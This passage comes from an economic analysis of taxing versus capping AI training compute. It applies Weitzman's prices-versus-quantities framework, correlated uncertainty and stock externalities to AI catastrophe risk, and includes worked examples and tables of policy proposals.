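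In Plan A, a 2026 policy scenario, countries would also cap their total production of AI chips and robots and sell tradable permits to build them. The revenue would go to citizens as a dividend. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) says the permits are equivalent to a tax on capital combined with a basic income, and suggests that they would be harder to evade than an ordinary tax because firms must buy them before they build. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the scenario also includes a pause in AI development once systems surpass top human experts, which could last as long as researchers needed to make more advanced systems safe.

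Counting new AI chips would not be enough if consumer hardware became a substitute. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* describes a plan in which governments might have to require permits for consumer chips, or have manufacturers redesign them so that they could not train AI, if production of consumer hardware were on course to reach about twice its current level.

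Taxes aimed at catastrophe are rarer. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, written in the GPT-4 era, Zvi responded to a proposal to tax each request to a language model. He proposed taxing training runs instead, at a rate that rises with their size. He argued that most of the danger comes from training, while most requests to a finished model are useful and fairly safe. A fixed tax on requests could even make things worse by favoring more powerful models. If a job takes a hundred requests to a small model or one request to a very powerful model, a tax of $1 per request adds $100 to the cost of using the small model and only $1 to the cost of using the powerful one.

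### Proposals aimed at jobs, revenue or energy

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) lists options that include taxes on chips, cloud computing and layoffs. Its summary gives several reasons for taxing AI, which are to raise revenue, make data centres pay for the costs they impose on communities, discourage layoffs and speculative investment, and check the power of AI companies. It does not list reducing catastrophic risk as a reason.

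One option is a token tax. Tokens are the short pieces of text, often parts of words, that language models read and write, and AI companies commonly bill by the token. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) argues for taxing tokens at the point of sale to protect public revenue and living standards if AI displaces workers. The tax would be a percentage of the price, 10 percent in the paper's example, so it avoids the distortion that Zvi described.

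Tokens are an awkward unit because the same sentence can produce different numbers of tokens in different models and languages. Irwin and colleagues would therefore set separate tax rates for different model families and have cloud companies audit the counts. They judge the token tax to be easy to audit and less of a threat to innovation than a tax on FLOP, but they haven't measured this.

A token tax has large gaps as protection against catastrophe. Faivre and Cen note that it does not cover training. Irwin and colleagues would also exempt sales to other businesses to avoid discouraging investment. And a lab that uses its own model to speed up its research sells no tokens, so the tax would miss what may be one of the more dangerous uses.

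Faivre and Cen suggest taxing windfall profits from large models whose dangers are hard to trace, but they recognize that such taxes do not price any particular harm. A 30 percent profit tax would not change which size of training run is most profitable, because the firm keeps 70 percent of the profit at any size. The revenue could pay for oversight, but the tax would not make the firm more cautious.

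| Proposal | What it counts | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti | Training compute per system | Ban above 10²⁴ FLOP | Preventing extinction |
| Aguirre | Compute per system, in training and in operation | 10²⁷ FLOP and 10²⁰ FLOP per second | Preventing superintelligence |
| World Economic Forum | Total compute for high-stakes training, weighted by risk | Left to the regulator | Safer development, with revenue for audits |
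| Plan A | New chips and robots | Permits for a capped total | Time to make AI safe, with a dividend for citizens |
| Zvi | Training runs | A rate that rises with size | Preventing catastrophe |
| Irwin and colleagues | Tokens sold to final users | 10 percent in their example | Revenue and living standards |
| Bornstein and Bedi | FLOP used to run models | A yearly cap | Efficiency, wider access and energy savings |

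### The case against a compute tax

Albrecht (2026), in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, argues mainly against taxing compute to slow automation or raise revenue. His first argument relies on a theorem by the economists Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees, which implies that governments should not tax goods that firms use to make other goods. Firms use compute for drug discovery, weather forecasting and fraud detection, so taxing it would make all of them more expensive. Albrecht quotes the economist Pascual Restrepo, who raised the same objection in the *Wall Street Journal*.

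The theorem assumes there are no external harms to correct. Economists support taxing coal, even though firms use it to make other goods, because of its externalities. The same reasoning applies to compute if training a very large model creates a risk for everyone. Restrepo's question is still a good argument for a narrow tax, because one that began only at the largest training runs would leave most weather forecasting and fraud detection untaxed. His question also applies to caps, since a cap that reduced compute by the same amount would make it just as scarce.

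Albrecht accepts the principle behind a Pigouvian tax but replies that compute may also benefit outsiders, because one firm's experience can lower costs for others and cheap computing makes new inventions possible. The best tax might therefore be negative. In the earlier example, a unit that did $40 million of expected harm and brought outsiders $15 million in benefits would warrant a tax of $25 million. If the outside benefits were $50 million, it would warrant a subsidy of $10 million. Albrecht does not recommend a subsidy, because he thinks nobody knows enough to design one, and he worries that people could justify any policy by asserting an externality. Supporters of a corrective tax have no good answer to that objection without a credible estimate of the danger.

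He also objects that a compute tax would raise little money. This matters a great deal for a plan to support displaced workers, but it hardly matters for a tax meant to prevent catastrophe. Such a tax would succeed if it led every lab to cancel its most dangerous run, even though it would then raise nothing from those runs.

Albrecht's practical objections are harder to answer. He doubts that a legislature can define taxable compute, because firms could relabel their work to escape a narrow definition, and a broad one would cover every device with a processor. A high threshold would exclude phones and laptops, but Faivre and Cen expect firms to restructure around any cutoff based on a model's size. Firms could also move their training abroad. A compute cap would have the same problems, so these objections count against using compute as the measure, whether a government taxes it or caps it.

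## How steeply damage rises near dangerous capabilities

The relative-slopes rule suggests a simple argument for capping AI compute. Damage jumps when a model gains a dangerous ability, such as designing a pathogen. Marginal damage must therefore be steep near that threshold, and a cap does better than a tax when marginal damage is steep.

The argument works if the regulator knows where the threshold is. If a training run of 50 units is safe and anything larger causes a catastrophe, a cap of 50 stops the firm at that threshold. A tax that limits the firm to 50 units on average will sometimes let it go over.

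Weitzman gives the example of a factory that needs a certain number of specialised ball bearings. A shortfall leaves machines idle along the production line, while a surplus just goes into storage. The planners know how many bearings they need because they wrote the production plan, but nobody has a plan that shows how much compute will produce a dangerous model.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

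Let q be the compute used in the largest training run, and let F(q) be the probability that the threshold lies at or below q. If crossing the threshold causes a loss of L, expected damage is L × F(q). Because the threshold's location is unknown, expected damage rises gradually with compute, even though actual damage jumps when the threshold is crossed. Marginal damage is L f(q), where f is the probability density of the threshold's location, and the slope of marginal damage is L f′(q).

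The table compares three beliefs about the threshold, all with a loss of $1,000 million.

| Belief about the threshold's position | Marginal damage at 48 units ($ million) | Slope at 48 units |
|---|---|---|
| Equally likely anywhere from 0 to 100 | 10 | 0 |
| Normal distribution, mean 50, standard deviation 20 | 20 | 0.1 |
| Normal distribution, mean 50, standard deviation 2 | 121 | 60 |

In all three rows, a threshold certainly exists and crossing it is equally bad. But in the first row, every unit of compute adds the same one percent chance of catastrophe, so a tax of $10 million per unit is exactly right whatever compute turns out to be worth. Only the last row has the steep curve that the argument for a cap depends on. A jump in damage therefore makes marginal damage steep only if we have a fairly precise idea of where the jump is.

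The size of the loss matters less than one might expect. At the best amount of compute, marginal damage equals expected marginal private benefit, so call both M. The slope of damage is then M × f′/f, and the cap does better when

f′/f > c/M.

The left side is the proportional rate at which marginal damage rises with each unit, and the right side is the proportional rate at which marginal private benefit falls. L does not appear on either side. At 48 units, marginal damage rises at a rate of 50 percent per unit with the narrow normal distribution and 0.5 percent with the wide one.

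A larger loss can still affect the choice between a tax and a cap by changing the best amount of compute. In a normal distribution, f′/f grows as q falls further below the mean, so a loss that justifies a stricter limit also strengthens the case for a cap.

Uncertainty about AI thresholds may be very wide. The training limits proposed by Miotti and Aguirre differ by a factor of a thousand, though partly because they aim to prevent different things. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to lie in each tenfold range between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. The top range then has the same one-third chance of containing it as the bottom range, but covers a hundred times as much compute, so each further FLOP adds less danger. Someone who thinks in multiples of compute may therefore see danger rising steadily, even though marginal damage per FLOP, which the formula uses, is falling.

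The regulator may also not have a probability distribution at all. Hill (2024), in *Prices vs quantities under severe uncertainty*, points out that Weitzman's result assumes one for both costs and damages. A regulator could average the first and last rows of the table, which would give a slope of 30 at 48 units, but the result depends heavily on the weights.

### Where the slope formula stops working

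Weitzman's formula treats both marginal curves as straight lines, which is a good approximation only when shocks are small. The approximation can fail badly near a threshold, because a small change in compute can move the firm to a very different part of the damage curve.

We can see how badly by using the narrow distribution and an invented firm whose marginal private benefit is 600 + θ − 10q, in millions of dollars. The shock θ is equally likely to be positive or negative. For each case below, we can compute the expected net benefit of the best tax and of the best cap.

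| Loss ($ million) | Shock ($ million per unit) | Formula's prediction ($ million) | Direct comparison ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±10 | Cap better by 25 | Cap better by 24 |
| 1,000 | ±100 | Cap better by about 2,500 | Tax better by about 170 |
| 100,000 | ±100 | Cap better by about 12,000 | Cap better by about 1,500 |

The formula is almost exactly right when the shock is small, but leads to the wrong choice of instrument when the shock is large and the loss is the same. If the large shock makes compute very valuable, the firm's gain from crossing the threshold exceeds the $1,000 million loss, so the best policy is to let it cross. A tax of $30 million per unit allows this, and still holds the firm to 47 units when compute is less valuable. Any cap tight enough to help when compute is less valuable would cost far too much when it is very valuable.

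Few people would accept such a trade for a true catastrophe, so the third case is more relevant. In that case, crossing is never worthwhile and the cap does better, as the formula predicts. But the formula overstates the cap's advantage about eightfold because it keeps the tax near the level that would be best without shocks. A sensible regulator would set a much higher tax, so that even a firm with very valuable compute stayed mostly below the dangerous level.

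Another problem arises beyond the threshold's most likely position, where marginal damage starts to fall. At 52 units its slope is −60, because a firm that has gone that far has probably crossed the threshold already and has less left to lose. With a loss of $1,000 million and no shock, the firm's marginal private benefit equals marginal damage near 48, 53 and 60 units. Net benefit is at a local minimum near 53 units and at local maxima near 48 and 60. Choosing between the two maxima requires comparing total benefits and total damage, because the slope at one does not show how good the other is. Net benefit is $17,121 million at 48 units and $17,000 million at 60, so the two are almost equally good.

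James Malcomson (1978) criticised the approximation in *A Critical Note on the Use of Approximations*, and Weitzman (1978) replied in the same issue of the journal. According to Hoel and Karp (2001), in *Taxes and quotas for a stock pollutant with multiplicative uncertainty*, Weitzman's reply modelled shocks that divide the slope of marginal cost by a random number. The 1974 formula instead uses shocks that move the whole marginal cost curve up or down.

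This can change which instrument is better. Let marginal private benefit be 24 − 2q/u and marginal damage be 2q, both in millions of dollars, where u is random with a mean of 1. Under a tax, the firm's use of compute, q, is proportional to u. At u = 1, the two curves are equally steep, so by the relative-slopes rule the tax and the cap would be equally good.

Two distributions of u with the same mean and variance can favor different policies. In the first, u is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal odds. In the second, u is usually 0.75, but one time in five a breakthrough raises it to 2. The best tax gives an expected net benefit of $64 million in both cases, while the best cap gives $61.7 million in the first and $66.5 million in the second. After the breakthrough, the taxed firm uses 10.7 units when the best amount is 8. A regulator would therefore need to know how likely rare, large breakthroughs are,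 which can't be worked out from an average slope and a variance.

Weitzman's earlier result that an uncertain response favors quantities does not apply to this example, because a change in slope here also changes the value of the last unit under the cap. In his footnote, that value stays the same.

Hoel and Karp write that economists had emphasised shocks to the level of the curve for their "mathematical convenience", not their realism. They see no reason to consider either kind of shock more realistic, though Watson and Ridker (1984), in *Losses from effluent taxes and quotas under uncertainty*, consider multiplicative errors more realistic. For greenhouse gases, Hoel and Karp found that taxes did better with both kinds of shock over a range of published damage estimates, though the kind of shock affected how much better they did.

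The safer method is to compare the two policies directly. Let q(t, θ) be the amount of compute a firm would choose under a tax t. The regulator looks for the tax that maximises

E[B(q(t, θ), θ) − D(q(t, θ))],

and does the same for the cap, allowing for cases in which the firm wants less compute than the cap permits. Watson and Ridker did something close to this for water pollution and other effluents, estimating expected control costs and damage from curved functions fitted to data. They could then look for the mix of instruments with the smallest expected loss. For AI, someone would have to supply the whole curve of expected damage, including the parts that no firm has reached.

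### Whether dangerous abilities arrive suddenly

Evidence about how capability grows with compute could narrow the range of plausible damage curves. Language models' average error in predicting text tends to fall smoothly as training compute grows, and developers can often forecast that error from smaller runs. But a regulator cares about whether a model can do tasks such as breaking into a computer network, and success at a long task can rise quickly even when the underlying skill improves slowly.

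Suppose an attack takes 30 steps, all of which must succeed, and each doubling of compute halves the chance of failure at each step. These numbers are also invented.

| Compute | Success rate per step | Success rate for the whole attack | Added success per extra unit of compute since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.1% | – |
| 2 | 90% | 4% | 4 points |
| 4 | 95% | 21% | 9 points |
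| 8 | 97.5% | 47% | 6 points |
| 16 | 98.75% | 69% | 3 points |

An evaluator who tested only the first and fourth models would report that the ability had appeared suddenly. The jump in danger would be real, because an attacker gains little from completing 29 of the 30 steps. But evaluators could partly predict it from the success rate per step, which rises noticeably before the overall rate does.

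The last column matters for choosing between taxes and caps. If expected harm is proportional to the success rate, marginal damage more than doubles at first and then falls, even though the success rate rises with every doubling of compute. Rapid progress between model generations therefore does not prove that marginal damage rises steeply, because each generation may use several times as much compute as the last.

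The shape is harder to see when each model is tested only a few times. If a model completes an attack in three of ten attempts, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. If its successor succeeds in six of ten, the range is 26 to 88 percent. These ranges overlap so much that the doubling could be luck, and a regulator could not estimate a slope from these results.

Official risk levels are even less informative about slopes. In February 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as High in cyber capability, as a precaution. According to *Path to Astra*, in September it named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the next level, Critical. This is strong evidence that OpenAI thinks the danger has grown, but it doesn't show how steeply, because even a model that improves gradually moves up a level all at once when it reaches the threshold. Successive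 models also usually differ in their training methods and the compute they use to answer. To find the slope with respect to training compute, evaluators would need to test models that differed mainly in training compute, on the same tasks and with enough runs to distinguish progress from chance.

Even a precise capability curve would not be enough to predict damage. A model that can complete an attack 69 percent of the time causes harm only if either someone uses it to attack or it attacks on its own, and defences then fail. Better defences could flatten the damage curve, while a single ability that defeats most defences could make it much steeper.

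### How firms respond to the price of compute

The comparison also depends on c, the slope of marginal private benefit, for which there seem to be no good estimates for AI. One could estimate it from how much less compute developers use when its price rises. If a one percent rise in price reduces use by ε percent, then c is the price divided by the product of ε and the amount used. At a price of $40 million per unit and six units of use, c is about $6.7 million per unit if ε is 1 and $13.3 million per unit if ε is 0.5.

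This simplifies the relative-slopes rule. If the tax is the whole price of compute, a cap does better when one percent more compute raises marginal damage by more than 1/ε percent, or more than one percent if ε is 1. At 48 units in the earlier table, marginal damage rises by about 24 percent under the narrow normal distribution, by 0.24 percent under the wide one, and not at all when every position is equally likely. Plausible errors in ε would not change the choice between a tax and a cap in those cases, so uncertainty about the threshold matters much more than uncertainty about demand.

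Racing complicates any estimate of c. In a standard economic model of a contest, n equal labs compete for a prize worth V, and each lab's chance of winning is its share of the total compute. If compute costs t per unit, the labs together use

V(n − 1)/(nt).

Five labs competing for a prize of $1,000 million use 20 units of compute at a price of $40 million per unit and 10 units at $80 million, spending $800 million in total either way. Racing labs in this model therefore respond to a tax, with ε equal to 1. If the prize doubles, however, their use of compute at any given tax also doubles, while a cap would hold it constant.

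The contest also violates an assumption of Weitzman's formula, which uses c both to predict how firms respond to a tax and to measure what society loses when they use less compute. In the pure contest, one lab wins the prize however much compute the labs use, so if all of them cut back equally, they lose nothing as a group. Their demand for compute would then greatly overstate its value to society. Real AI development also produces useful products, so it falls somewhere between this contest and Weitzman's model, and data on chip purchases alone could not show where.

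A lab may also face an all-or-nothing choice. If it can win a contract worth $500 million only by completing a run of ten units, it will buy all ten at any tax below $50 million per unit and none at a higher tax, so no tax rate would make it choose five. Weitzman notes in a footnote that without the usual convexity assumptions, there may be no price that produces a given amount.

All-or-nothing responses can favor taxes over caps, even though they might seem to do the opposite. Goodkind and Coggins (2015), in *The Weitzman price corner*, studied polluters that respond to a tax by cleaning up completely or not at all. They found that when costs are very uncertain, these responses give a tax an extra advantage, which can reverse a recommendation to use a cap.

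This could happen in AI if chips are scarce. Suppose a firm can obtain at most ten units of compute. Its marginal private benefit at q units is either 5 − 0.1q or 1 − 0.1q with equal odds, and marginal damage is 0.4q, all in millions of dollars. According to the formula, the firm's use under a tax would vary by 20 units above or below its average, which makes a cap better by $60 million. But the firm can use only between zero and ten units. Under the tax of $2.4 million per unit that the formula's method recommends, it uses ten units when its benefit is high and none when it is low, and the expected net benefit is $12.5 million. The best cap, six units, gives $9 million.

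## When private gains and dangers rise together

Uncertainty about damage has so far made no difference to the choice between a tax and a cap. In the 1970s, Adar and Griffin also found, in *Uncertainty and the Choice of Pollution Control Instruments*, that pollution taxes, standards and auctioned pollution rights do equally well on average when only the damage is uncertain.

Stavins (1996), in *Correlated Uncertainty and Policy Instrument Choice*, showed that uncertainty about damage affects the choice between a tax and a cap when it is correlated with uncertainty about private benefit. A breakthrough that makes compute more profitable may also make it more dangerous, and a firm will respond to the profit but not to the danger. Weitzman's original paper contained the idea, but for two decades environmental economists generally treated uncertainty about damage as irrelevant. The exception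 is now standard, and Pizer and Prest include it when they summarize Weitzman's result.

### Adding uncertain damage to the model

Let marginal private benefit be a + θ − cq, as before, but let marginal damage be m + η + dq. The new shock η, which has a mean of zero, is the difference between actual marginal damage and what the regulator expects. The regulator knows neither shock when it sets the policy, so the best cap is still q̂ = (a − m)/(c + d) and the best tax is still t = a − cq̂. Under the tax, the firm uses q̂ + θ/c.

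The two policies therefore differ only in the θ/c units that the firm adds under the tax, or gives up if θ is negative. Those units are worth

tθ/c + θ²/(2c)

to the firm, and the harm they do is

(m + dq̂)θ/c + ηθ/c + dθ²/(2c²).

Since t equals m + dq̂, the first terms cancel. Subtracting harm from benefit and averaging over both shocks gives

Δ = σ²(c − d)/(2c²) − cov(θ, η)/c.

The first part is the relative-slopes rule. The covariance, cov(θ, η), is the average of the product θη. It is positive if compute tends to be more dangerous than expected when it is more valuable than expected, and a positive covariance favors the cap.

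For example, let a = 24, m = 10, c = 2 and d = 0.5, in millions of dollars. The best cap is 5.6 units and the best tax is $12.8 million per unit. If θ is +2 or −2 with equal odds and damage is certain, the tax does $750,000 better than the cap. Now suppose that marginal damage is $1.5 million higher than expected whenever compute is worth more than expected, and $1.5 million lower whenever it is worth less. The covariance is 2 × 1.5 = 3, so Δ = 0.75 − 3/2 = −0.75. The cap now does $750,000 better, although neither slope has changed.

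The table shows what happens when compute is worth $2 million more per unit than expected. The losses are the same when the signs of both shocks are reversed.

| Marginal damage | Best amount | Amount under cap | Amount under tax | Loss under cap ($ million) | Loss under tax ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.5 million higher than expected | 5.8 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 0.05 | 0.80 |
| As expected | 6.4 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 0.80 | 0.05 |
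| $1.5 million lower than expected | 7.0 | 5.6 | 6.6 | 2.45 | 0.20 |

In every row, the firm uses one more unit under the tax than under the cap, and that unit is worth $13.8 million to it. The unit does $13.05 million of harm if damage is as expected, but $14.55 million in the first row. A tax lets activity expand when it proves more valuable, which is harmful if the same news makes it more dangerous. The tax also works badly when compute proves less valuable than expected, because the firm cuts back when compute is also safer than expected.

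*Future of US Carbon-Pricing Policy* (Stavins 2020) gives the same explanation for pollution. Firms that pay a tax clean up less when cleanup turns out to be expensive. If the costs and benefits of cleanup are positively correlated, this is also when it would do the most good. During a heat wave, for example, people need more electricity for air conditioning while strong sunlight turns more of the exhaust from power plants into smog. A cap with a safety valve, which lets firms buy extra permits at a set price when demand is high, could fail in the same way.

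### How strong the link has to be

Let β be the covariance divided by σ². It measures how much marginal damage rises, on average, when marginal private benefit turns out to be $1 higher than expected. The tax does better when

c(1 − 2β) > d.

If β is more than one half, the cap does better no matter how flat marginal damage is. In the example, β is 0.75.

The test also works in percentages, because at the best amount of compute, expected marginal private benefit equals expected marginal damage, so a 10 percent rise in either is the same number of dollars. Suppose a surprise raises the value of the last unit of compute to the firm, net of chip and power costs, by 10 percent. The cap does better than the tax if that surprise also tends to raise the unit's expected harm by more than 5 percent. As long as the policy is already about as strict as it should be, regulators can apply this test without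 putting a dollar value on a catastrophe.

The test weakens the argument for carbon taxes. The slopes in Pizer's model seemed to favor the tax by a huge margin, but a β of one half would remove its advantage even there.

Stavins concluded that plausible values can change the usual recommendation from a price to a quantity, while the opposite reversal seems less likely. The formula suggests this is partly because a β just above one half is always enough to favor a cap, but favoring a price when damage is steep can take a much more strongly negative β. In the earlier steep case, with c = 2 and d = 10, β would have to be below −2, meaning that each extra dollar of private value came with more than two dollars less harm.

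Economists took another two decades to apply this result to climate policy. According to Stavins's 2020 review, Larry Karp and Christian Traeger did so in 2018 with a model based largely on DICE, a well-known model of the economy and climate. They found that a cap did better than a tax in many cases, because lasting technological progress lowers both the cost of cutting emissions and the damage from an additional ton. Stavins writes that the choice for carbon now depends on the size of this effect relative to that of the slopes. These results show that realistic correlations can be large enough to affect the choice between a tax and a cap, but not how common such correlations are across environmental problems.

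Stranlund (2015) shows in *A Note on Correlated Uncertainty and Hybrid Environmental Policies* that correlated uncertainty also undermines the simple rule of using a tax when marginal damage is constant, because that condition is then neither necessary nor sufficient for a tax to be the best policy. In the example, where marginal damage rises with a slope of 0.5, the tax would be exactly right if marginal damage always fell by 25 cents for each unexpected dollar of private benefit.

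### The sign for different AI surprises

Whether AI's private value and danger rise together depends on the kind of news. The signs below come from reasoning about how each kind of news would affect both, not from measurements.

| Surprise | Value of one more unit of compute to the firm | Expected harm from that unit | Covariance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling works better than expected | Rises | Rises | Positive |
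| Algorithms become more efficient | Rises or falls | Rises | Positive or negative |
| Models get better at finding software flaws | Rises | Rises if attackers gain more, falls if defenders do | Positive or negative |
| A safety advance makes models more reliable | Rises | Falls | Negative |
| Demand for harmless products booms | Rises | Stays the same | Zero |
| An accident shows that models are less safe than people thought | Falls | Rises | Negative |

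**Scaling.** Suppose a lab's latest training run produces a model with abilities that the lab did not expect for another two generations. The next run is now worth more to the lab. If the danger comes from general ability, the next run is also more dangerous, and a tax would let the lab expand just when the danger has risen. This is probably the best reason to expect a positive covariance between private gains and dangers in AI. The link would be weaker if larger models improved mainly at harmless work, such as translation.

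**Efficiency.** More efficient algorithms let each unit of compute do more work, so each unit can do more harm. But they do not always make another unit more valuable to the firm, which may already have done most of the work it wanted. In the report's first example, marginal private benefit was 100 − 10q and marginal damage was 10 + 5q. If efficiency improves by 10 percent when the firm is using six units, the value of another unit falls from $40 million to $37.4 million, while its harm rises from $40 million to $47.3 million. At three units, the value rises from $70 million to $73.7 million, and the harm also rises. The covariance between marginal benefit and marginal damage is negative at six units and positive at three. AI labs have kept buying more compute as algorithms have improved, which suggests that the covariance is positive in practice, although other things have also increased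 their demand.

Companies will pay for a model that finds flaws in their own software, and criminals can use the same ability to break in. Whether the danger rises with the private gain depends on who benefits more from further progress, attackers or defenders. If defenders get the model first and have time to repair their systems, more compute might reduce the expected harm. If attackers get it at the same time, or if repairs are slow, the harm probably rises. Rules about who may use a model can therefore affect whether a tax or a cap on compute works better.

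A method that made models follow instructions more reliably would reduce the danger and lead customers to give the models more work. A cap set before the discovery would hold the firm back after expansion had become safer, while a tax would let it grow. The last row of the numerical table has this kind of correlation between gains and danger, and the tax does $2.25 million better there. But the improvement has to be real, because a method that only hid failures from customers would increase sales without reducing the danger. People might then trust the model with tasks where a failure would do more harm.

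If more people want AI to write advertisements, compute becomes more valuable but no more dangerous, so the choice between a tax and a cap depends only on the slopes. But if that demand also raised the reward for beating rivals, labs might skip safety tests, which would make each unit of compute more dangerous and the covariance positive.

A serious accident could drive customers away and also show that the regulator had underestimated the danger. A taxed firm would then reduce its activity just when a reduction was most useful, although it would be responding to lost sales rather than to the danger.

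### News that changes the slopes

Surprises can also change the slopes, a possibility the formula leaves out. Horan and Shortle (2021), in *The Song Remains Not the Same*, examine cases in which a curve's height and slope change together. Good news about scaling would probably change both, because it would mean the value of compute falls more slowly as a lab uses more of it.

Suppose that in the example c is 1.5 when θ is +2 and 2.5 when θ is −2, while η is still +1.5 when θ is positive and −1.5 when θ is negative. The best cap is still 5.6 units, with an expected net benefit of $39.2 million. The best tax is now about $13.6 million per unit, with an expected net benefit of almost $40 million. The tax does better by about $0.8 million, even though the covariance between θ and η is still 3.

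The result reverses because the change in slope means good news raises marginal private benefit much more. At 5.6 units, marginal private benefit is now $4.8 million above its expected value instead of $2 million, while marginal damage is still only $1.5 million above its own. A regulator therefore needs to know how much each value rises at the amount of compute firms actually use, not just that both rise.

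### What an estimate for AI would need

There is no well-known estimate of this covariance for AI. Counting the signs in the table would not provide one, because one large surprise can outweigh several small ones with the opposite sign. If the surprises are independent, their covariances add up. Suppose scaling contributes +3 and progress in safety contributes −2, while total σ² stays at 4. The total covariance is then 1, and Δ in the example is 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, so the tax still does slightly better.

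Long-term trends would not provide an estimate of the covariance either, because it includes only surprises that arrive after the regulator sets a policy and before it can revise that policy. If compute becomes both more valuable and more dangerous over a decade, and the regulator expected and planned for this, the comparison between taxes and caps does not change.

Researchers would therefore need forecasts before each new generation of models and measurements afterwards. To measure private value, they could ask labs how much compute they expect to buy at various prices and compare the answers with what the labs later buy. They would have to separate demand for useful products from demand created by the race, since only the former benefits the labs as a group. To assess danger, they could ask experts to predict how models trained with different amounts of compute will do on tests of dangerous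 abilities, and then run the tests. They would also need evidence about how defences respond.

The resulting sample would be small. If researchers had ten pairs of surprises and found a correlation of 0.5 between value and danger, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.9, so they could not even tell whether the covariance was positive. Studying many abilities within each generation would provide more data, but abilities that improve together are not independent observations.

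## What accumulates: stock and flow externalities

The harm from a flow externality, such as noise, depends on current activity, while the harm from a stock externality depends on what has accumulated. Carbon dioxide is a stock externality because it goes on warming the planet long after it is emitted. Weitzman's formula assumes a flow. Training an AI model uses chip time and electricity only while it runs, but it leaves behind a model, and often methods that other developers can use, so in this respect AI may be closer to carbon dioxide than to noise.

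### Why carbon seems to call for a tax

In *Regulating Stock Externalities Under Uncertainty*, Newell and Pizer (1998) worked out how accumulation changes Weitzman's formula. In their model, each year's emissions add to a stock, and a share s of the stock survives into the next year. Yearly marginal damage rises with the stock at slope d, and marginal private benefit falls with the year's emissions at slope c.

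Under a tax, firms emit θ/c more than the regulator planned. Compared with a cap, this flexibility is worth σ²/(2c) to them on average. But sᵘθ/c of the extra emissions is still in the air u years later, and the expected extra harm in that year is ds²ᵘσ²/(2c²). Adding up the harm over all future years, with a discount rate of r and shocks that do not carry over from year to year, gives

Δ = σ²(c − dP)/(2c²), where P = (1 + r)/(1 + r − s²).

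The persistence factor P equals 1 for a flow and rises as the stock lasts longer or people care more about the future. If d grows at rate w each year, s² becomes s²(1 + w).

For carbon, Newell and Pizer used a survival rate of about 99.2 percent, a discount rate of 5 percent and a growth rate of 2.5 percent, which make P about 25. Because carbon persists, the slope of damage counts about 25 times as much as it would for a flow, which favors a cap. The tax still does better because c is about 184,000 times d. The slope of damage is small because the existing stock is large. In 1998, the carbon that people had added to the atmosphere was about 34 times what one more year of emissions would add.

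In the first year, the best tax produced an expected gain of about $745 million, compared with $225 million for the best cap. The tax's gain was nearly five times the cap's over ten years and a little over twice the cap's over forty. For a one-year policy, the cap would do as well as the tax only if the slope of damage were 7,300 times the estimate.

Persistent cost shocks, a low discount rate, slow decay of the stock and fast-growing damages all strengthen the case for a cap. A nearby threshold in the stock also favors a cap, while a distant one may justify a tax now and a cap later. Newell and Pizer found that when the stock is at least 20 times the yearly flow, a cap can be better only if the best policy cuts emissions by 40 percent or more, or if damages steepen much faster than costs.

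Hoel and Karp (2001), in *Taxes versus Quotas for a Stock Pollutant*, also favored taxes for greenhouse gases, and calculated that key estimates would have to be wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 to reverse the result. They also considered how long a policy stays fixed. If a tax and a shock both last five years instead of one, firms gain about five times as much from their flexibility. But the extra emissions also build up for five years, and the extra harm is about 25 times as large because it depends on the square of their total. Frequent reviews therefore favor the tax. When the regulator could respond to the observed stock, moving from yearly to ten-year reviews lowered the slope of damage at which the cap became preferable by a factor of nearly 60.

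### When surprises last

Hoel and Karp assumed that cost shocks are independent from one period to the next. Parsons and Taschini (2011), in *The role of stocks and shocks concepts in the debate over price*, show why this assumption matters by dividing a fixed total of emissions among several years.

The same reasoning applies to compute. Suppose a firm may use 30 units over three years, its marginal private benefit in each year is 100 − 5q in millions of dollars, where q is that year's use, and nobody discounts the future. The best plan is ten units a year, with a marginal benefit of $50 million. If a surprise raises the marginal benefit by $15 million in the first year only, the firm should use 12 units that year and nine in each of the other two. A tax lets firms shift their use between years in this way, but a yearly cap does not unless firms can bank and borrow permits.

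If the surprise instead raises the benefit by $15 million in all three years, no year is better than another for using compute, so the best plan is still ten units a year. A cap produces that plan. Under a tax of $50 million, the firm would use 13 units a year and exceed the three-year total by nine. Parsons and Taschini conclude that when shocks are permanent, the accumulation of greenhouse gases is no reason to prefer a tax, and the choice again depends on Weitzman's comparison of slopes.

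Lasting surprises also create the positive covariance that led Karp and Traeger (2018), in *Taxes Versus Quantities Reassessed*, to favor caps in many cases. If engineers discover a cheaper way to make clean electricity, future emissions fall, so a ton emitted today adds to a smaller future stock and does less harm. In the simplest version of their model, the test is again whether c(1 − 2β) exceeds d.

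The effect is stronger when an innovation spreads slowly, because it then changes current costs little and future emissions a lot. In Karp and Traeger's baseline for carbon, which fixes policy for five years at a time, the tax does better if firms adopt more than 30 percent of an innovation within those five years. Karp and Traeger estimate from patent data that firms adopt about 30 percent. When they lowered the rate at which people discount the future from 1.5 percent to 0.5 percent, the cap did better in every scenario. The choice for carbon is therefore much closer than a margin of 1,000 suggests.

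Frequent reviews do not remove this argument for a cap either. Berreby, Wang and Wang point out in *Prices versus Quantities Revisited* (2021) that Newell and Pizer's reason for worrying about persistent shocks depends on a regulator who does not react as errors build up, whereas Karp and Traeger's depends on one who does.

Many surprises in AI probably last, because labs retain discoveries such as better training methods. Others, such as chip shortages, are temporary. If a discovery makes compute more valuable for years, labs will train and deploy more in those years, which enlarges the stock. If each addition is more dangerous when the stock is larger, this year's additions will also do more harm. Even a boom in demand for harmless products could make this year's additions more harmful in this way if it lasted.

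### What AI leaves behind

Carbon dioxide is a single gas, but AI development leaves behind several things that differ in how long they last and whether anyone can take them back. One is a model's weights, the numbers set during training. Anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model.

| What accumulates | Does it decay? | Can anyone withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Hardly, though better methods may replace them | No |
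| Released model weights | No, though better defences can make them less dangerous | No, once people have copied them |
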